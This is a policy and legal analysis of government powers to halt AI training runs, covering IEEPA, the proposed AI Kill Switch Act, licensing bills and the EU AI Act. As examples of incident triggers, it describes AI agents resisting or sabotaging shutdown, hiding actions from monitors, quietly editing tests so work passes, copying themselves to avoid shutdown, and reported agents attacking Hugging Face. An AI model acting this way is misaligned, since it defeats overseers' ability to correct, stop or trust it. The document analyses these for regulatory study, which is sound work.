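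The government might not owe compensation for a stop order. In the gold mine case, the Supreme Court treated a wartime closure as a regulation rather than a taking, because the government had not taken possession of the mines. A laboratory could argue that a long halt destroyed its business, but it would have to overcome that precedent. The government therefore has a financial reason to close a project rather than take it over.

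Owners might also get no compensation for an unlawful seizure. Truman's lawyers argued that the steel companies did not need an injunction because they could claim compensation afterwards, but Justice Black pointed out that earlier cases cast doubt on such claims when officials had no authority to make the seizure.

### Code and models as speech

The free-speech argument against controls on models comes partly from disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged export rules that required him to get a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then loosened the rules. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech, though it accepted that courts may consider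 what the code does when someone runs it.

Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code, since no one can read them as an explanation of an idea. A laboratory could argue that its choices about what a model should say are editorial, but that argument does not easily cover a run that nobody outside the laboratory has seen. An order to stop computing restricts conduct more than publication. The First Amendment would probably do more to protect a researcher forbidden to publish a training method or a developer forbidden to release weights openly.

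Anthropic won its speech claim in California by showing that the government had punished it for criticism. If a president halted a training run soon after the laboratory's chief executive publicly criticized him, the company could make the same argument without having to show that model weights are speech.

### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory trains its models in its own data centre in Texas. Americans hold 85% of the laboratory's shares, a Gulf state's investment fund holds 10% and a Japanese company holds 5%. Employees tell the White House that AI agents now do most of the research on an internal model, and that each new version takes less time to produce than the last. Nobody has been hurt, and the model has no customers. The president wants to halt the training run tonight.

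A president might sign a declaration that foreign intelligence services are trying to steal the model, then use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to prohibit the laboratory from running training jobs on its cluster. The theft risk is plausible, but it is a better reason to guard the weights than to stop the run. To justify stopping it, his lawyers would have to argue that every improvement to the model makes a theft more dangerous.

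The requirement of a foreign interest is a bigger obstacle, because shareholders own part of a company but not its chips. The government would reply that the Act covers "any interest", and that the Treasury's sanctions rules count indirect ones. But when the Treasury blocks a foreigner's property, it automatically treats a company as blocked only if blocked people own at least half of it. The two foreign investors together own 15%, and neither is under sanctions. The government would have a better argument if a Japanese bank had made a loan secured on the chips, because the bank would have a direct claim to them.

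The president could freeze the Gulf fund's shares and block its next investment with less legal risk, but the training run would continue for as long as the laboratory had money.

His other options are no better. He has not proclaimed a threat of war, so section 706 covers only radio. The laboratory has not refused to fill a military order, so officials cannot seize its plant. Title I of the Defense Production Act might let him divert the chips, if it has not lapsed and the government has a defence use for them. If he relied on his inherent power instead, he would have to persuade a court that Congress had left the question open.

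The laboratory would probably win in court, but its executives would probably still save a checkpoint, stop the run and sue the next morning, because a wilful violation of IEEPA can bring up to 20 years in prison. A judge might rule for them within a few weeks. The government would then appeal and ask for the ruling to be suspended, as Truman's lawyers did. If the case took as long as the steel case, the run would be halted for nearly eight weeks under an order that was probably unlawful. Meanwhile, the laboratory's researchers could keep using its finished models to plan the next run, unless the order covered those too.

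## The AI Kill Switch Act

The president had to stretch laws that Congress wrote for sanctions, strikes and wars in order to halt the Texas laboratory's run. The AI Kill Switch Act would give officials a law written for AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

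The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models, and the Homeland Security secretary could order them to use it after a serious incident. The secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian computer networks.

### Which companies and models it covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a 2026 U.S. House of Representatives bill, defines a "covered technology" as an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. Because the test uses market prices, a developer that owns its chips cannot avoid coverage by citing its lower costs.

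A company is a "covered entity" if it meets three conditions:

1. It operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one.
2. It offers that technology to third parties through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
3. Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. A partner at the law firm Reed Smith, quoted in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, called the revenue threshold "very, very high" and expected few companies to reach it.

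The revenue condition fits new models badly. If "such technology" means one particular model, a model launched this year would not meet the condition, because it earned nothing last year. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so on that reading the bill could not have covered it before 2027. Officials would say the phrase means a whole product, such as Claude, and the sponsors probably want that reading. But a company told to shut down its newest and most capable model would have good reason to dispute that interpretation in court.

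As written, the bill also leaves out most open-weight models, which people download and run themselves. Rep. Ted Lieu confirmed this in an August interview with CNBC, which his office republished as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). He called these models a difficult problem because a developer cannot fix a model that other people have already copied and changed.

The secretary would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The bill lists factors to weigh, including the burden on small businesses, how companies deploy their models, and the need to reach companies whose work could advance military or cyber capabilities. A secretary might use this power to cover internal models, or to raise the thresholds until almost nobody qualified. A company could argue that the power to "update" a definition does not include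 removing a condition that Congress wrote into it.

### What companies would have to build

Every covered company would need the technical means to stop inference, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that look dangerous, and shut the model down. When writing the detailed rules, CISA would also have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a model's output, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says developers would have to be able to throttle their models, but the bill's text only makes the secretary consider requiring this.

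This duty may be more useful than the power to give orders. Its penalties of up to $2 million a day would give companies a reason to fix faults, such as OpenAI's failed automatic shutdown, before an emergency.

The duty has two weaknesses. The bill requires an audit only after the secretary has issued an order and the company has confirmed compliance. CISA could use its subpoena and investigative powers earlier, but nothing requires it to test the switches. The bill also excuses any violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this exception also applies to emergency orders, so a company whose switch failed on the day it was needed could avoid a penalty by repairing it within 30 days.

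California's legislature passed a bill with a similar duty in 2024. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before they started training. Its definition of a full shutdown expressly included stopping the training itself, which H.R. 9917 does not mention. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a way to shut down customers' training runs. The bill gave no official an emergency power to order a shutdown, and the state attorney general would have enforced it in court. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that rules aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models caused harm. His administration now recommends shutdown orders, and Wiener will enter the House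 in January, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### What counts as an incident

Before giving an order, the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determine that "a covered incident has occurred". An incident is any of the following, if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

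- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered technology;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the AI system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

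The bill's examples of loss of control are an AI system disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission, undermining a monitoring system, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The words "has occurred" rule out an order based on a forecast. The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only to describe the graduated measures that companies might have to prepare. Even with convincing evidence that a model would attack the power grid next week, the secretary would have to find that something on the list had already happened before issuing an order.

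An official looking for a reason to act against a widely used model could probably find one, because concealment and loss of control need not cause any damage to qualify. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to make software pass its tests, and the agent quietly edits the tests instead. The agent has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended, and if it hid the change from a monitor, it has also concealed an action. Developers report this kind of behaviour fairly often. Any order would still have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

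### The order and its clock

An order may include any of the four actions that companies must be able to carry out. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of what it did), tell users about the order where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then check compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review. The secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident, the company and the actions ordered, but the bill sets no deadline.

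| Deadline | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| 15 days after a company becomes aware of an incident | The company must report it to the secretary |
| 48 hours after an order | The company may petition the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force |
| 5 days after the petition | The secretary must answer, and silence counts as a refusal |
| 60 days after the order | Last day to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it |

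Fifteen days is a long time for an AI incident, and the period would start only when a company realised that it had one. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July, so its deadline would have been 4 August, three weeks after the attack ended.

Once the secretary issues an order, the company has few ways to contest it. The secretary also decides the petition against the order, and a company that uses the full 48 hours could wait a week for a refusal. The appeals court has no deadline. It took more than six months to rule on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and refused to suspend the designation in the meantime.

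Orders under the bill also have no expiry date. If a company repaired the fault three months later and the secretary still refused to lift the order, the deadlines for petitioning (48 hours after the order) and for seeking review in the appeals court (60 days) would already have passed. The company might be able to challenge the refusal under general administrative law, but the bill itself provides no way to do so.

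### Would it have covered Hugging Face?

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face attack and the Commerce Department's shutdown of Anthropic's models, but the bill's text makes both claims doubtful.

OpenAI described the attack as part of an internal evaluation. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* and Anadolu Agency both point out that the exclusion for structured testing might have prevented an order. The government could best reply that this was no longer a test once the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in "a controlled environment" and nobody was controlling the agents inside Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Developers need some exclusion, or they would have to report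 every dangerous behaviour they deliberately provoke in a laboratory. A sentence limiting the exclusion to tests that stay inside their intended environment would solve the problem.

Another obstacle, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes, is that the bill focuses on products offered to third parties, and OpenAI had not released the research model. An order against GPT-5.6 Sol would have been easier to defend.

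Fable 5 is a worse fit for the bill. The government complained about a jailbreak, and the bill has no trigger for weak safeguards. The model had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or harmed anyone. Even if the bill had been law in June, the Commerce Department would probably have used an export letter.

### An unreleased model that improves its successor

A company's unreleased model might speed up work on its successor, as at the Texas laboratory. If the model is doing what its developers want, no incident has occurred, no matter how fast the progress is, and the secretary cannot act.

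If the company's monitors catch the model hiding some of its experiments, that is an incident, because concealment is on the list and everyday research is not structured testing. The company could still argue that it is not a covered entity, because a covered entity must offer "such technology" to third parties and earn $500 million from it, and this model has earned nothing.

Officials could reasonably argue that the secretary can act on an incident involving any of a company's expensive models, because training cost alone makes a model a covered technology, whether or not anyone can buy it, and one popular product is enough to make the company a covered entity. The wording also supports the narrower reading. Under either reading, a laboratory that sold nothing would be outside the bill unless the secretary changed the definitions.

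If the secretary did issue an order, it could stop inference, which would prevent the researchers and their agents from using the model and so interrupt the cycle of improvement. Training is not on the bill's list of actions, but an order "may include" those actions, which suggests that it might include others. Officials could therefore argue that halting the successor's training run was also proportionate. The company would cite Lieu's CNBC interview, in which he said, "We don't slow down how they build their models," and described the bill as applying after a developer completes a model and finds a serious flaw in it. The emergency order in the rival FRONTIER Act would expressly cover development and internal use, according to Crowell & Moring.

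### A released agent that resists shutdown

The bill works best on a commercial product. Suppose a company earned well over $500 million last year from an agent that customers use through the internet. An engineer tells the agent to stop, but it blocks the instruction and keeps working. This is interference with a lawful shutdown, so the secretary could issue an order the same day if the company or someone else reported it that quickly.

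But the order would require the company to do what it had just tried and failed to do. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an extreme example, in which an AI attacking air traffic control has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked its operators out. Fining the company would not restore their access.

An order is more useful against a company that can stop its model but does not want to, perhaps because it considers the fault minor or expects to lose customers to a competitor. If the company has lost control, the government would need to order others to act, such as the data-centre operator who can cut the power or the cloud company renting machines to a copy of the agent. However, the secretary can give orders only to "the covered entity at issue". A cloud company might qualify by selling access to the same model,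 but a small hosting firm would not.

### The price of saying no

Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) that OpenAI's revenue was running at almost $70 billion a year by late September.

$70 billion ÷ 365 = about $192 million a day

$20 million ÷ $192 million = about 10%

The maximum daily fine would therefore equal about 10% of daily revenue. The estimate is uncertain, since reports in August had put the annual rate at just over $40 billion. At that lower rate, the fine would still be only about 18% of daily revenue. For a company that only just met the $500 million threshold, or about $1.4 million a day, the fine would be nearly 15 times daily revenue.

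If most of OpenAI's income came from the model in question, paying the fine would be cheaper than obeying. But a large company would have other reasons to comply. The attorney general could ask a federal court to order the company to stop, and the court could hold executives who defied it in contempt. Customers might also leave a company that was openly running a model the government had called out of control. However, court proceedings take time, and the secretary cannot impose the fine without notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Unlike export law, the bill has no criminal penalties.

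### The case for the bill

One supporter, Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, says that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. Another, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, cites controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to other servers to avoid a shutdown. Neither claim proves that companies would neglect the problem without a law, but OpenAI's failed shutdown suggests that at least one leading developer had not solved it.

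Lieu and Moran also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As they describe it, the poll covered the companies' duty to build the switch, and voters who support that duty may be less willing to let a cabinet secretary use the switch.

Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, argues that the requirement would help business because customers will trust agents that their developers can stop. If he is right, companies already have a commercial reason to build the switch. A legal duty would matter more for a company tempted to cut corners to release a model first.

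The best argument for the order power is that the government has already shut down models without it. Lutnick's June letter gave no reason, relied on a disputed reading of export law and offered no way to appeal. Under the bill, the secretary would have to identify an incident, choose a proportionate response, report to Congress and defend the decision in court. These are real limits, but the bill leaves the export powers in place, so an official who could not meet them could still send a letter like Lutnick's.

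### The case against it

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion. The Hugging Face timeline supports him, since the attack ended before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. His objection is much weaker against the duty to build the switch, because a company that notices a problem can use its own switch without waiting for the secretary.

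Thierer also expects a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and then stop competing to do better. Newsom made a similar point in his veto message. Regulation sometimes has this effect, but companies currently have no minimum to meet, and they would still be free to build and advertise better switches. The concern would be more serious if CISA wrote detailed technical rules that quickly became outdated.

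He warns that American law does not bind Chinese developers, so the bill could put American companies at a disadvantage. Keeping a working switch probably costs little for companies that earn at least $500 million from a model. A shutdown order would be much more expensive, and the possibility of one might lead a foreign hospital or bank to choose a worse model that Washington could not switch off. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in US technology.

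The objection that officials could abuse the power is harder to answer. Thierer calls a government kill switch over an information system "extraordinarily dangerous" if officials misuse it, and Reason cites a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch that failed partly because of fears for free speech. The bill has no clause forbidding retaliation. Its triggers, which include concealment and unintended goals, are so broad that a secretary who wanted to punish a company could probably describe some real incident in a way that met them. The courts might eventually recognize the pretext, as Judge Lin did in California, but the model would be offline while they decided.

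Reason also reports concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. However, Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the published draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Despite the article's title, the bill was introduced ten days after the draft date, but the sponsors had plainly started work before they could have known about the attack. They may still have hurried, and the bill would benefit from another draft because its definitions might exclude the incident they cite.

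### Where the bill stands

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, their fourth-ranking post, on 18 November. He wants Congress to pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January, and told Bloomberg Government that it "can be done in a lame duck session", the weeks between an election and the arrival of the new Congress. If it does not pass by then, it lapses and he will have to reintroduce it.

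He would then have more allies. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Moran now co-chairs a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen House members, Lau and colleagues report. But Democrats will have only 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto any bill that passed. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that some lawmakers wanted certain companies to preserve a kill switch, but that Congress had not agreed on which proposals to include in a final bill.

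## Licensing bills and the power to suspend or revoke

H.R. 9917 would let developers train any model until something went wrong, and officials would then have to show that it had. Under a licensing law, training is illegal until a regulator approves it. Officials can stop a licensed project by withdrawing that approval, and a project that never applied is already illegal.

The difference between licensing and a power to stop projects matters most when nobody is sure whether a project is dangerous. If officials need proof before they can act, the project continues while they look for it, whereas a developer who needs a licence has to wait. Licensing also puts the regulator in a stronger position in court. A company fighting a stop order asks a judge to restore a freedom it already had, but a company without a licence asks for something it never had, and judges rarely order a regulator to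 grant a licence on the spot. The drawback is that harmless projects have to wait too.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sen. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced this bill in September 2026 as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses humans in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. But the power to stop ordinary frontier projects comes mostly from its rules on "advanced" AI, defined as any system trained with at least 10^25 operations (single steps of arithmetic). A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year, The Standard reports.

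A threshold of 10^25 operations is low. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can perform perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them would reach 10^25 in about 29 days. At $2.50 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $17 million, compared with the $100 million threshold in H.R. 9917. S. 2938, a 2025 bill that the U.S. Congress has not passed, set its threshold at 10^26 operations, as President Biden's reporting rule did.

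The bill would begin with a pause. According to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, or deploy one that was not yet released. Models already on sale could keep running, so a developer's researchers could presumably keep using them. The developer's AI agents could still suggest improvements, but nobody could lawfully train the next large model to test those suggestions. The pause might also stop a company from using its own unreleased models, depending on how broadly officials and courts read "deploy".

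If somebody found a dangerous flaw in a model already on sale, the ban on fine-tuning could stop its developer from retraining the model to fix it, unless the law made an exception for repairs.

The pause would start at once and last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). That could take a long time. The Department of Homeland Security opened two months after its founding law passed in 2002, but it mostly absorbed existing agencies, whereas this department would have to recruit AI specialists whom companies pay very well. The condition would also give the president a lot of control over the length of the pause. A president who wanted to stop AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty, while one who wanted to speed up AI could shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules.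 President Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

Once the pause ended, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The plan requirement matters most for an intelligence explosion because officials could refuse a training run before it started, when there would be no checkpoints to find.

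### Disconnection, forfeiture and prison

The department could also order a company to disconnect an existing dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands.

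Roll Call reports that Casar told reporters the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign the department should watch for, which is a much weaker rule than a ban. If the ability to deceive people made a system illegal, the department could probably find grounds to shut down any leading model on sale today.

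The sponsors also changed the definition of superintelligence during drafting. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The version they introduced three weeks later requires a system to surpass humans in most fields. Under the earlier wording, a developer could have argued with officials for months about whether its current model was already illegal.

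Under the bill, company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Export law has the same maximum but requires a wilful violation. Prosecutors would have an easier case under the bill because they would not have to prove that an executive knew the conduct was illegal. Some violators could instead be banned from the industry for 10 years. Companies could lose their authorisation, and the worst offenders would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

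Tom's Guide reports that the government could also seize intellectual property and assets connected with a violation. These would probably include the model's weights, and seizing the weights would amount to a takeover unless officials destroyed or sealed them.

This bill would make it much easier for the government to stop the Texas laboratory from the earlier example. The laboratory would need authorisation for a run above the threshold, and the department could withdraw that authorisation without the president having to find a foreign interest in the chips or place a military order. How soon the run had to end would depend on whether the department had to hold a hearing first.

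### How regulators suspend licences now

The US Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a federal agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to put things right before suspending or revoking its licence. It makes exceptions for wilful violations and when public health, interest or safety requires faster action. Nuclear and aviation regulators both have emergency powers of this kind.

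The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make an order effective immediately. The licence holder can demand a hearing and ask a hearing officer to suspend the order on the ground that it rests on mere suspicion or error, but the reactor stays off in the meantime. In late March 1987 the commission learned that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping in the control room. About a week later, on 31 March, it ordered the plant to shut down, although no accident had happened. One of the two reactors was already off for refuelling, and the other had to stop. The owner had to replace managers and retrain staff, and neither reactor restarted until 1989, more than two years after the order.

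The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft type on the day it decides to. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. On 12 March the agency still maintained that it had no basis for grounding the MAX, although regulators in China and Europe had already done so. On 13 March, after satellite data showed that the two flights had behaved similarly, it issued an emergency order that grounded the MAX for 20 months.

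The FAA therefore took three days after the second crash, or four and a half months after the first, to use a power that takes effect immediately. It delayed because it was deciding whether the evidence was good enough. An AI regulator might find that decision even harder, since a project that was improving too fast might not cause an accident. Peach Bottom is a more encouraging precedent, because the commission acted on evidence that the operators were careless, without waiting for harm. The AI equivalent might be a developer whose staff ignored alarms, as OpenAI's did in June.

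Aviation also has a better review process than H.R. 9917. If the FAA suspends an airline's or pilot's certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to challenge the emergency finding. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, must rule on that challenge within five days and on the whole appeal within 60. H.R. 9917 has the same 48-hour and five-day deadlines but no independent board.

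Licensing would also help officials find a project. The commission knows where every American power reactor is and stations inspectors at each plant. An AI regulator with similar records would know which data centres hosted licensed runs and who was responsible for them. But a laboratory with a suspended licence could copy its checkpoints to another site, whereas a reactor that has shut down is hard to restart in secret.

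Nuclear law also lets the commission take over a plant if Congress declares a war or national emergency. The commission can then suspend licences, enter the plant, recover its nuclear material or operate it, but must pay just compensation. Because Congress must act first, this power is slow to use but harder to abuse.

### Emergency powers in other bills

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model bill in April 2024 that combined permits with much broader emergency powers. The bill would have created an agency to license the most capable AI systems. In an emergency, the agency's administrator could have ordered a general halt to advanced AI work and taken control of laboratories and their equipment. The administrator alone could have declared an emergency for up to 60 days, and the president could have declared a longer one.

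The model bill would have been better suited to an intelligence explosion than either the Sanders bill or H.R. 9917, because officials could have stopped every leading laboratory at once without having to find a fault in each. But it would also have let one appointee shut down an industry for two months on his own judgment. The aviation model would be safer because an outside body would rule on the emergency within days.

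The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), by Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, takes a middle course. Its emergency order would cover development and internal use, so officials could act on a model before it had any customers, but they would have to justify each order.

### What the states can stop

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. These mostly give officials information, and none requires a licence that an official could withdraw.

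California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, which could give officials early warning about a project with no customers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework, so California could fine a developer that promised to pause in certain conditions and then kept training. OpenAI takes in $1 million in less than eight minutes, based on the annual revenue of $70 billion that Axios reported.

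New York's legislature first passed a rule that would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's, and the final version dropped that rule. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than in California, but the state will still have no power to issue an order in response.

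### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments, and Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that nobody can legally enforce it.

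An auditor could find a problem early, and a board could stop a training run much faster than a regulator could. But the board answers to shareholders, who may lose a lot of money if the run stops. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company whose public promises mislead customers, but such a case takes months or years and would not stop a run.

ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reported in September that Trump planned an AI Force and an official to lead federal AI policy. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head what he now called the Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). A president cannot give a new body powers that Congress has not granted. Clayton could collect intelligence about a project and press other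 officials to act, but an order to a company would have to come from an official with statutory authority, such as Lutnick.

According to MeriTalk, Sanders's office argued before the accord that no AI company had "taken meaningful steps" to back up its promises to halt dangerous work. That was unfair to OpenAI after its August pause, but the accord still lets each company decide when to stop and restart.

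### Arguments against licensing

Licensing can be slow. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took almost four years to approve two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. At OpenAI's recent pace, a regulator that took even six months to review each model would fall several models behind, and developers might respond by changing old models in ways that did not need a new application. Congress could set a deadline for each decision, but it would have to decide what happens when the regulator misses one. If the model goes ahead by default, the burden of proof returns to the state. If it does not, an underfunded regulator could stop the industry by accident. The nuclear commission shows that a regulator that approves projects slowly can still stop them quickly.

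Expertise is a more serious problem. The department would have to judge unreleased systems that only their developers understand well. Licensing helps in one respect, because the applicant must produce the evidence and the regulator only has to find it unconvincing to refuse a license. The bill would create a board of scientists to advise the department. But the FAA relied on Boeing employees for much of the certification work on the 737 MAX and missed a fatal flaw. An AI regulator would be tempted to rely on developers in the same way. It could reduce that risk by paying outside testers itself, though they would need privileged access, as METR had at Anthropic.

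Licensing may also protect the largest companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers and safety staff that a start-up can't. The threshold in the Sanders bill makes this worse, since many smaller companies far from the frontier can afford a $17 million training run. A threshold of 10^26 operations would exempt most of them, but a clever small company could train a dangerous model below it, especially by training it on a larger model's answers. It would be fairer to keep the low threshold for registration and require approval only above a higher one.

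ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, warned that a ban would sacrifice medical advances, scientific research and lower costs for families. A pause would also delay those benefits, though existing products would stay on sale. Casar said that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who supports H.R. 9917, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Several current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed Sanders's bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

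### What the new Congress might do

Both versions of the Sanders bill are in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January. Rep. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original House sponsors, wants a pause on advanced AI to be at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1", The Standard reports.

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join the Democrats. Trump has promised not to rein in AI, and few Republicans seem likely to override his veto for a bill that creates a new cabinet department.

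Democrats have not agreed on how to handle AI either. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, would not rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their committees' jurisdictions. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not given a position.

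The FRONTIER Act may have better prospects. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might advance a revised version without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. It would override only weaker state laws, leaving California free to adopt the shutdown orders that Newsom's administration has recommended.

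## The European Union's power to restrict or withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets officials take an AI model off the market. The Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do a wide range of tasks. It applies to any company that offers one in the Union's 27 countries, including American companies. The AI Office, which is run by the Union's executive, the European Commission, has sole authority to enforce these rules, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

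The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the Union. The Act presumes a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the threshold Sanders and Casar later chose for their American bill. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

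### From a question to a recall

The Commission can act on its own suspicions or on a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act.

The European Commission would normally begin by using *Article 91* of the AI Act to demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is obeying the Act. If that information is not enough, *Article 92* lets the Commission's AI Office test the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The office can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel.

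The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the testers request the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and any level of access that the developer's employees have. The testers can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what they did.

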